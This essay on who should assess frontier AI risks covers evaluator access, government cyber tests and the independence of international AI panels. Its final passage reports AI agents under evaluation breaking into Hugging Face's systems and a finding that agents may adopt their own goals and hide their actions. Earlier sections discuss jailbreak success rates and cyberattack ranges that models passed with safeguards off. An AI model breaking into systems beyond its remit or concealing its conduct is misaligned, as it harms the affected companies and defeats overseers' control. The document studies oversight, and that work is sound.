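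Large computing budgets matter less for these tasks than the ownership figures suggest. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but testing one can be cheap. In the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyberattack test, the median successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in model usage, so a dozen runs would cost roughly $2,000. A university could afford that, although building the test took the institute five months. But a university can't buy the version of the model that the institute tested, which had its cyber safeguards turned off.

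People who have trained frontier models are better placed to judge narrower questions, such as whether a low score means the model lacks an ability or the testers prompted it poorly, and whether the answers to a test could have leaked into the training data. A panel needs a few such people, but others can choose the threshold.

How much testers can discover also depends on how much of the model's internal workings they can access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next word, and can train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, they can inspect and change all of its internal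 workings.

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. Testers who ask 1,000 times and only read the answers have a 90% chance of never seeing it. If they can see the model's output probabilities, they can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. A model that refuses to explain an attack may be unable to do so, or may only have been trained to refuse. Testers who can retrain it on harmful examples can find out which.

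Outside evaluators also need enough time. The EU code of practice says that most outside evaluations need at least 20 business days, but evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, using methods they already have. The code also calls for "appropriate" model access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues think it could mean anything from black-box to white-box access, depending on how large an advance the model is.

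Wider access has drawbacks. Testers who can retrain a model and study its filters learn how to get around them, and a leak would give attackers the same knowledge. Longer tests can delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with precautions such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised document rooms. Most of them work at outside research groups that would benefit from more access, but these precautions are routine in other industries.

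### The case for company experts

Companies have access to their models before academics do. When OpenAI warned in August 2026 that Astra might reach the company's Critical grade, a professor who wanted to write a test for that grade had no OpenAI model at that level to try it on.

Tests also go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for cyberattack tasks. Three months later, AISI cut the estimate to 4.7 months. At that rate, if academics take a year to fund, build and publish a test, models will by then be able to complete tasks about six times as long as they could when the project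 started.

AISI has had this problem itself. It built a simulated 32-step attack, The Last Ones, that it estimated would take human experts 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. The target was a small, weakly defended company network with an entry point that AISI had planted. AISI then worked with the security firm SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted entry point.

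Constantin (2026) reported on 2 December, in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, that OpenAI's models beat the test range the first time AISI used it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If a government institute with early access and specialist help can be that far behind, academics working from published papers will probably do worse.

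A test can still be useful after the best models pass it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so the test distinguished one generation of models from the next, though it can't measure how much more the newer ones could do. Company staff have the same difficulty, because seeing a model early doesn't tell them how to build a test it will fail. Their access is a reason to consult them early, but only a weak reason to let them set the grade.

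### Judging evidence that someone else holds

People can judge evidence they didn't produce. IPCC authors assess other researchers' papers, and IARC's working groups rate experiments they didn't run. Academics can do the same with the figures AI companies publish.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber "jailbreaks" (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards), against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside statistician can work out that the share getting through fell from 41% to 8.5%, and that an attacker who tried ten unrelated tricks, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have about a 59% chance that at least one worked, unless OpenAI's monitoring caught him first. But she would need the test set to tell whether the requests resemble those of real attackers, or whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar ones.

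The company therefore decides which questions outsiders can answer. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers can publish only their best runs, or report results only with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak. Outside evaluators sometimes have to trust what a company says about results it doesn't share. OpenAI once assured METR, an independent evaluation group, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR could not check this. Any panel that relies on company evidence, as the UN AI Panel partly must, has the same problem.

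Climate science is much more open than frontier AI, because most of its data are public. Pesticides are a closer match, since makers supply many of the studies, but academics could obtain glyphosate and run their own tests. Before a frontier model's release, nobody outside the company can test it without permission, and afterwards the public version has safeguards that can hide its capabilities. Models also change faster than pesticides. A study of glyphosate from the 1990s is still about the chemical on sale today, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after giving the first Astra its Critical grade.

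Models that anyone can download are the main exception. The AI Index lists these as the second most common type of notable release in 2025, after models available only through the developer's servers. Academics have white-box access to any model they download, so they can try out testing methods on it. They still can't be sure that the methods would work on the most capable models, which are also the ones companies disclose least about.

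### What access academics have in 2026

Much of the access that companies offer academics is for doing science with AI rather than testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI announced free use of its advanced models through 2027 for 100,000 academics, each of whom can invite four colleagues. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), the programme is aimed at scientific and mathematical research. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, from the generation before the one OpenAI was about to grade Critical. The offer gives a critic of OpenAI little that a paid subscription wouldn't.

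Other schemes reduce the cost of using models. OpenAI also runs a Researcher Access Program that gives credits for qualifying projects, according to R&D World. *After the Award* (2026), a study of access programmes for academics, lists several from Anthropic, including one for external researchers and another that gives credits for scientific projects. It also lists the US government's pilot research resource, and credits for Anthropic's and Google's services that researchers can get through the University of Toronto and Stanford. Credits help academics run more tests on a released model, but don't let them switch off its safeguards or see its internal records.

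Companies have sometimes let outside researchers use unreleased models, on strict conditions. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to models including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited participants to safety research and barred them from sharing their access. OpenAI could read their prompts and the model's answers to enforce the terms, and could withdraw access. Each condition has a good security reason, since a stolen login to an unreleased model could do serious damage. But these conditions also let a company see what its critics are looking for and shut them out.

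*Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* drew on interviews with researchers and found that lack of access often limited their work, and that the kind of access they needed varied by field. It proposed a "research API", a separate connection that would let outsiders study closed models in more depth than ordinary customers can. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended that an independent body mediate access. If that body chose the researchers, companies could no longer pick their own critics, as they still could if they only offered more generous terms.

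Some researchers would still have to pass security checks, and only a few might be admitted to the most dangerous tests. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, nevertheless recommends that security concerns not get in the way of safety-critical work. Guaranteed access for a dozen vetted people would probably be more useful to an academic panel than free subscriptions for 100,000 people.

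### Government testers

A government institute can get access that most professors can't. AISI, which the British government founded in 2023, says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and with the cyber safeguards off, and concluded that the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's Critical grade for both Astra models. This gave the public an outside check on OpenAI's judgement of its own product.

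AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the results don't show how the models perform in public use, where safeguards are on. The simulated network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on this network, so the public can't yet compare them with rivals' models, though AISI expects to test those later.

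The timing was also poor. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI had released the model. A test longer than four days might have found more, and an earlier report would have told customers and other governments about the danger before the release. The delay mattered less in this case because OpenAI had already graded the model Critical. It would matter much more if AISI found a danger that the company had denied.

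A testing institute also has its own interests. It answers to a government that may want AI companies to invest in the country, and it needs those companies' cooperation to get access to their next models. Nothing suggests that either interest affected the Zero Energy report, whose findings were alarming. But the report was an easy test of the institute's independence, because it agreed with a company that had already given its own product the worst grade.

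Staffing may also be a problem, since only nine of the 442 new AI PhDs in the North American survey went into government in 2024. Academics could help by reviewing an institute's methods and results, because they can check a test's design, the number of attempts and the conclusions without using the model. AISI published a technical report on Zero Energy, which makes some of these checks possible. With the full transcripts, reviewers could also check whether the testers had misread a failure or accidentally given the model a hint.

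### Public computing power and company advice

Both *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* and Hao and colleagues favour shared computing resources to help researchers whose universities can't afford enough chips. An academic could use them to retrain a downloaded model and see whether its safeguards survive, or to try a new test on many models before giving it to a government institute. But even unlimited public chips wouldn't let her run a model whose files stay on OpenAI's servers. Public computing power therefore helps more with designing tests than with verifying company claims.

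Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that universities need enough computing capacity to test claims without depending on the firms they are evaluating. The American pilot falls short of this because it relies partly on credits from AI companies.

Whatever access academics get, a panel will still need to hear from company staff. It could give them the role IARC gives its Invited Specialists, who inform the group but have no vote. Staff might tell the panel only what suits their employer. The panel could reduce this risk by writing the questions itself, putting the same ones to every developer, and asking for internal test reports and transcripts as well as testimony. If some companies handed over their transcripts and others refused, the panel could say so in its report.

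An academic panel would also have to decide in advance how to grade a model when evidence is missing. If it copied IARC's Group 3, "not classifiable", the company that disclosed least would get the mildest verdict. It would do better to assume that a model has a dangerous ability whenever its maker withholds the evidence needed to rule that ability out.

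## Does academic involvement make people trust an assessment more?

Even if a panel obtains a company's transcripts and grades its model carefully, few people may believe the grade. Governments hope that involving professors will make it more believable. The most direct test of this comes from research on food. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) told Americans about a planned research project and varied who would carry it out.

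### Kellogg's, Purdue and a fair study

In the first experiment, 526 people read about a partnership to study whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. The possible partners were the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning science organisation. Each participant saw one of the 15 possible combinations of these partners, chosen at random.

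Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate seven statements, including that the partners would "work hard to avoid biasing their results" and that they would hide unwelcome findings. The perceived fairness score was the average rating, with the hostile statements reverse-scored. A second experiment, with 627 people, concerned the possible health benefits of new genetically modified grains and replaced the disease agency with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

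Including Kellogg's lowered perceived fairness by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Including the Union of Concerned Scientists raised it by 0.41 and 0.27. Purdue's effects, 0.21 and 0.18, weren't statistically significant, and the government agencies made almost no difference. The average scores for some of the combinations show what happened:

| Partners | Fairness, trans fats | Fairness, modified grains |
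|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Kellogg's and Purdue | 4.23 | 4.20 |
| All four partners | 4.56 | 4.80 |
| Purdue alone | 5.17 | 5.05 |
| Purdue and the Union of Concerned Scientists | 5.48 | 5.32 |

People didn't distrust the university, since Purdue alone scored more than a point above Kellogg's alone. But when the two worked together, their score was closer to Kellogg's than to Purdue's. Purdue may have helped a little. Pooling the two experiments gives a gain of about 0.19 points, which would be statistically significant but is less than a quarter of the company's penalty.

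Besley and colleagues also asked 222 people to comment on the trans fat partnerships in their own words. Of those whose partnership included Kellogg's, 69% called the company a problem, and one wrote that its involvement "makes me think of the tobacco industry and all that corruption". Another 30% of the comments suggested that the other partners might keep Kellogg's in check, and people tended to trust Purdue more than the others to do this.

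If people judge AI panels the same way, then when a panel includes both professors and company engineers, the engineers will reduce people's trust in it more than the professors will increase it.

The credit participants gave the Union of Concerned Scientists is surprising, because the group campaigns openly for causes. IARC treated Christopher Portier's job with a similar group as a conflict of interest and denied him a vote. The participants seem to have cared more about whether a partner stood to make money than about whether it had taken a side. The public may therefore see a panel as neutral when a conflict-of-interest officer would not.

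The participants in these experiments were online workers paid 40 or 75 cents, not a representative sample, and the partnerships were hypothetical. The researchers used only one or two examples of each type of partner, chosen because students in an earlier test had liked them better than similar organisations. A less popular company might have done worse than Kellogg's. On the other hand, people may be more willing to accept AI engineers if they believe nobody else understands the models.

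### Can safeguards win the trust back?

A follow-up study, *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, tested whether better rules could make up for a company's involvement. In its first experiment, 1,263 people were told that critics had complained about conflicts of interest in earlier research on trans fats. Some then read about one of three safeguards.

An agreement to keep the partners at arm's length from the university's researchers raised perceived fairness by 0.42 points, and an independent advisory board raised it by 0.28. A promise to publish all data and analyses raised it by 0.17, which wasn't statistically significant. Partnerships that included Kellogg's scored 0.96 to 1.27 points lower than Purdue and the Union of Concerned Scientists without Kellogg's.

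The second experiment, with 1,076 people, tested the safeguards in combination. Purdue paired with Kellogg's scored 4.45 without safeguards and at most 5.20 with them, while Purdue paired with the Union of Concerned Scientists always scored at least 5.51. Two or three safeguards worked no better than one.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes, as Buterin does, that visible rules will make a process credible to outsiders. But the participants read only a short description of each rule, and may have doubted that the partners would follow it. In an earlier survey cited by Besley and colleagues, people who had attended FDA advisory meetings were more satisfied and more willing to accept the committee's decisions if they thought its procedures were fair. Some of them may have called the procedures fair because they liked the decisions, but people who watch a committee at work might well care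 more about its rules than people who read a paragraph about them. A panel needs such rules to prevent capture, even if they do little to increase public trust.

### When people know the verdict

Besley's participants never learned what the research had found. Real panels publish their conclusions, and people may judge a panel by whether they like what it concluded. *Industry-Dominated Science Advisory Boards Are Perceived To Be Legitimate* (2020) described hypothetical EPA science boards with different shares of academic and industry scientists, and included each board's recommendation. Participants thought industry-dominated boards were more inclined to protect business, but the mix of members had no effect on how legitimate they considered a board. Stricter recommendations made a board seem more legitimate.

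Another experiment on EPA boards found that membership did affect ratings. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Government science boards are seen through a political lens*, all but the most conservative participants generally rated boards with an academic majority highest. The most conservative participants' ratings depended little on who was on the board.

Both studies could be right if people judge a panel by its members until they have a recommendation to react to. If that also holds for AI, the public would probably believe a panel that called a model too dangerous, whoever sat on it. Professors would be most useful when a panel had to say that a model was safe enough, but the first study suggests that they might not help much then. A panel could at least publish its members and rules well before its verdict. Besley and colleagues note that people may dismiss a result they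 dislike if they hear it before learning how the researchers reached it.

### Doctors reading about a drug

Expert readers may react differently from the public. For *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues sent Dutch psychiatrists the summary of an invented trial of an invented antipsychotic. Half the versions disclosed that a drug company had funded the trial and that one of the trial's authors consulted for the company. The 395 psychiatrists who finished the survey rated the summary's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

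The psychiatrists didn't mark down this trial for its funding, although on average they gave 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence a study's results. They did find the trial less credible when the new drug beat the existing one (4.29) than when it didn't (5.10), perhaps because they knew that journals favour positive results.

Experts may rely more on the methods and lay people more on who is involved, since a psychiatrist can spot a small sample and most people can't. But the two groups also did different tasks. The psychiatrists had a description of the trial to assess, while Besley's participants had little to go on except the partners. Besley and colleagues also dropped anyone who couldn't recall who the partners were, whereas Tijdink and colleagues didn't check whether the psychiatrists had noticed the disclosure. Some psychiatrists may have assumed that a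 company pays for any trial of a new drug, even without a disclosure.

Other trials with doctors have had conflicting results. Tijdink and colleagues cite one in which 269 American internists had less confidence in results when they saw that industry had funded the research. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence of a large effect. Nobody seems to have given experts and lay people the same report with the same disclosure, which would show whether the two groups react differently.

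Experts' own ties to industry may also affect how much they trust an assessment. Psychiatrists who had recently been visited by a drug company representative rated the invented trial 0.63 points higher than those who hadn't, and those with research experience rated it 0.6 points lower than those without. These comparisons weren't randomised, so they don't show that the visits changed anyone's judgement. Still, an AI specialist who has worked with AI companies may be less troubled by their involvement than the public is.

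### "Independent" does not mean "academic"

Polls on AI regularly find strong support for independent testing. In a Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, 72% of US adults said independent experts should run safety tests on AI systems before release. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 48% chose the government and 37% the companies. Many people wanted more than one kind of tester, since the figures add up to more than 100%.

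Support was even higher in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,690 adults in which 89% backed independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Respondents were also suspicious of rules that the AI industry proposes for itself, which 43% thought mainly served the companies and 9% thought mainly protected the public. Another 33% didn't know enough to say.

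Neither poll asked about academics. "Independent experts" could mean professors, a security firm, or a non-profit such as METR. An auditor whom OpenAI picks and pays under the White House accord might count as a "third party". So these results show that people don't want companies to assess themselves, but not which outside assessor they would prefer.

A 2025 survey of 2,000 adults by the firm Bryson Gillette comes closer to answering this question, because it named university researchers as an option. It was a project of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute's report on the survey, reports that 69% would most trust AI researchers or international bodies for guidance on AI safety. That figure combines researchers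 at universities and non-profits with international organisations, so it doesn't measure trust in university researchers alone.

The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), do put university researchers at the top of the list. But one person in five trusted nobody, and those who knew least about AI trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. One description of advanced AI in the survey mentioned critics' warnings of "extreme risks" alongside the claimed benefits, and reading those warnings may have made respondents less inclined to trust the companies.

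Many people also have no settled view. When Verasight asked respondents whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine if a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Either a respected panel or a good advertising campaign might persuade this group.

### Why people trust AI scientists less

The public trusts AI scientists less than scientists in general. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using national surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, AI scientists averaged 2.97 in February 2025 and scientists in general 3.56. Climate scientists had averaged 3.62 in late 2023. The gap in perceived competence was less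 than half as large, with AI scientists at 3.65 and scientists in general at 3.91.

Walter and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a fear that AI research has unintended consequences, the item on which AI scientists scored worst. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) also found that 69.5% of 2,519 adults expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes. But this fear can't be the whole explanation, because in 2025 AI scientists trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52 points).

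The Annenberg surveys treated AI scientists as a single group. Some respondents may have pictured a professor and others an engineer at OpenAI, so the low scores may partly reflect feelings about AI companies. A panel could also include epidemiologists, security researchers and statisticians, whom the public might not see as AI scientists.

AI scientists have one advantage over climate scientists, in that views of them depend less on politics. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but the gap for AI scientists was 0.28 in 2025. Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considered AI very risky for society. A 2026 Annenberg survey found almost no difference between the parties on AI regulation, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*.

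Americans trust scientists more than business leaders, but a panel that presents itself as academic could lose some of that advantage among Republicans. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, a Pew Research Center report (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026), found that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest, while 37% of all adults had that much confidence in business leaders. Republicans were less positive about universities. Only 46% said that universities contribute at least quite a bit to American science, compared with 71% of Democrats, and 56% of Republicans said the same of private companies. At least in the United States, it might therefore be better to introduce panel members by their relevant work than by their university.

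### Trust and trustworthiness

All of these studies measure whether people trust an assessment, not whether it deserves that trust. People sometimes trust assessments that don't deserve it. Readers trusted the IPCC's incorrect claim about Himalayan glaciers for over two years, and researchers cited the Roundup review for years after a court case had revealed Monsanto's part in it.

People can also trust a source more because they don't know who funds it. *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* examined trust in the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which received tobacco industry funding. Participants trusted the foundation's involvement in science more before they understood who funded it. The study concludes that sending tobacco money through a third party makes the resulting science seem more trustworthy. An AI company could get the same benefit by funding a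 panel through a foundation or a university.

Most people can't correct for this because, as *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* points out, those who have to act on a scientific finding rarely get the data and code behind it. A panel that wants people to trust it only as much as it deserves should therefore disclose its funding prominently, even if that lowers its ratings.

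Much less is known about how governments and companies judge academics. No comparable experiment seems to have tested whether ministers, regulators or AI executives find a report more convincing when professors sign it. The trials with doctors are the nearest substitute, and they suggest that readers with technical training may pay less attention to who was involved. A ministry with its own AI specialists might react similarly, but one without them would have to rely on names and titles, as the public does. Officials also don't always see academics as neutral. In 2017 the EPA restricted academic scientists' eligibility for its main science boards, saying this would protect the boards' integrity, while critics saw it as a way to weaken regulation.

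## How independent are the international scientific reports on AI?

A ministry without its own AI specialists can already turn to two international reports with eminent academics' names on them. The International AI Safety Report covers risks from the most capable models. The report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) covers the benefits and harms of non-military AI in general. Governments can use both to learn which claims about AI they can treat as established, but neither report grades models. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN AI Panel.

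### The International AI Safety Report

The report began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the British government led 28 countries and the European Union in launching the report. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

More than 100 experts contributed, but a team of just over 30 wrote the text. Most of the writers work at universities, think tanks and non-profits. None listed a frontier AI developer as their employer, though one works for Apollo Research, which evaluates OpenAI's models. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an Expert Advisory Panel, which gave "technical feedback only". The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.

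Eighteen companies and 30 organisations listed as civil society also reviewed the draft. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whose products the draft assesses. Some of the civil society organisations fit that label only loosely. NASSCOM is the Indian technology industry's trade association, and SaferAI and the Alan Turing Institute both employ members of the writing team.

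The writers decide the final text. They take up reviewers' comments "where appropriate", and Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the result. No government or company can strike out a sentence, so the report is better protected from states than the IPCC's summaries. But the IPCC eventually publishes every comment with the authors' reply, and Bengio and colleagues describe no such step. Outsiders can't see what changes OpenAI asked for or whether the writers made them.

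The report lists its contributors in detail but does not name its funders. Britain evidently bears much of the cost, since nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for Britain's AISI and the Crown owns the copyright. The other five work for Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. AISI therefore helps to run a report that has to assess the evidence on model testing, including evidence that AISI produces.

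Contributors' affiliations are public, but the report has no section declaring their shares, grants or consulting work, all of which IARC would ask for. This gap matters more because the writers have wide freedom to choose evidence. Bommasani notes that the first edition could use work that had not been peer reviewed if the writers judged it original, influential and open about its methods and limitations. AI research moves so fast that excluding unreviewed papers would leave the report badly out of date, but including them makes readers depend heavily on the writers' judgement.

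### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly set up its panel in August 2025. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* invited experts to apply for unpaid three-year terms. Guterres said in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies (the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies) reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 places.

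In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 people the Secretary-General had proposed for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, voted against the appointments before the panel had written anything, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Paraguay also voted against. Ukraine abstained. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, it supported the initiative but saw a potential conflict of interest in the expert Russia had nominated. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

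Oweke, who took part in UN talks on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the negotiations behind the panel in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have some link to the panel so that they could give it administrative guidance. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that left out rules of procedure. The UN AI Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the conflict-of-interest rules that would restrain them, whereas at the IPCC, member states adopt such rules.

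### Who the members work for

In the press release for the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN says that members serve "independent of any government, company or institution". The panel's official list, *Panel Members*, gives employers for 38 of the 40 members. By main post, 26 are at universities or academic institutes, seven are at companies, and five are at public research bodies, a health non-profit or, in co-chair Maria Ressa's case, a news site.

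Four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, as Oweke points out. They work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Of the other three company members, one works at the Russian bank Sberbank, one at the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing, and one is chief executive of CoastGIS, a smaller firm. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic. At least three of the 26 academics also co-founded an AI business or are partners in one.

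The UN balanced the Panel's membership by nationality, which hides some members' ties to American employers. The four members from American technology companies count as Ethiopian, French, German and Italian. Another six work mainly at American universities, and only two of them count as American. In all, a quarter of the Panel works mainly for American universities or American-owned companies.

Some members also have ties to governments. The Russian member chairs his country's national AI ethics commission, and the Japanese member chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under the Cabinet Office. Serving "in a personal capacity" means that they don't take instructions from their governments in this role, but they still have reasons to avoid embarrassing them.

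The European Union (2025) adopted a stricter regulation for the scientific panel that advises it on its AI Act, under which the panel's experts should be independent from any provider of AI systems. The UN AI Panel's four members from American technology companies would not meet that standard. Without them, the UN panel would lose some knowledge of how frontier companies work, but it could have heard from them as non-voting specialists.

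### Who pays, and who runs the office

The Panel's named donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on the fortune of eBay's founder. The UN doesn't pay the Panel's members, so their employers, whether a university or Meta, in effect also subsidise its work.

Accounts differ on where the secretariat sits. Oweke writes that governments didn't want to give the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on a working group of many UN agencies. Critics of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI place the secretariat inside that office. The Panel's September statement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), settles most of this. The secretariat includes people from ITU and UNESCO as well as the office, so governments got the mix of agencies they wanted. But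 the office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate it, which governments had wanted to avoid.

According to the same statement, the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. These are strong formal protections, but Gill's office also helped select the members and has its own policies to promote. At the launch of the preliminary report, he described the realities in it as "independently verified", which is too strong a claim for a document that 40 people wrote in about six weeks.

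### The preliminary report and its critics

The Panel published that report on 1 July 2026, days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden responded with *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that nobody outside the Panel can tell whether it has been captured, but they don't accuse it of that.

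Their best point, and the easiest to check, is that the report names its donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and that the Panel has published no declarations of members' interests. Publishing the 40 declarations would cost the UN almost nothing. Other bodies do more. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings. Even the IPCC, which keeps its declarations confidential, has a committee that reviews them.

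They also complain that the report smooths over disagreement, although the Panel's mandate is to document it. They overstate their case slightly by quoting the report as saying that "no member endorses every point". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) actually wrote that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", which leaves open that some do. But Ressa's account of the drafting supports the complaint. In an automatic transcript of the launch briefing from the United Nations, she calls the report "the minimum we all agree on" and says the most contested findings needed the most negotiation.

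A report limited to what all 40 Panel members accept is useful to a government that wants findings that are uncontroversial, but less useful for frontier risk, where officials need to know whether five members or 35 expect a danger that the rest doubt. The IPCC addresses this problem by using fixed terms for confidence and describing competing views. The Panel could print a count of members' estimates beside each disputed claim.

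Tucker and colleagues also argue that the report's claims about capabilities rely heavily on figures from developers and people close to them, even though the report warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems. For example, *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, from the security blog flyingpenguin, traces a box on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model to two pages by Anthropic and a post by Mozilla, which was taking part in Anthropic's programme for the model. Some outside evidence existed, since AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April and the Panel's figures run through May. Where only company evidence exists, the Panel can hardly ignore it, but it could say who ran the test behind each claim.

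The critics' last main complaint is that the report prioritizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk without explaining why, and that this focus matches the research interests of prominent Panel members. They are right that the Panel should explain how it chose its topics. It is more doubtful that the report neglects other harms. Of its eight headline findings, three concern frontier capabilities, the few companies that train frontier models, or AI agents. The other five concern unequal access, languages, the conditions countries need to benefit from AI, the erosion of shared facts, and human rights.

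In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the report's wording instead. He argues that its definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" leaves out the people who design and train them, and that governments may copy this omission into policy. He concedes that the report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. Bengio likewise told reporters at the launch that people develop the technology under rules and incentives that society can change.

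The Umeå group disclosed its interests. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and the group's lab has grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. She and Tucker had also advised the UN on how to set up the Panel, in *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025). Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, noted that it has received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the Panel's donors, so a shared donor didn't prevent the criticism in this case.

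### What has changed since July

The Panel doesn't seem to have answered the critique directly. Its September statement does rule out UN review, which addresses one worry, that governments might filter the findings.

There is less to report about members' interests. The March 2025 draft of the founding resolution, as quoted by Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), required experts to fully disclose "financial, professional, and personal interests" that might affect their impartiality. According to Citizen Portal's automated summary of a UN briefing, an official said that the final resolution requires safeguards against conflicts. But members can disclose interests to the UN without the public learning of them, and no declarations or recusal rules seem to have been published. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 25 September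 that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The Panel's first thematic brief, published four days earlier, shows why recusal rules matter. It covers an incident over the summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel concluded that basic security practices had been overlooked and, more seriously, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It released the brief as an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

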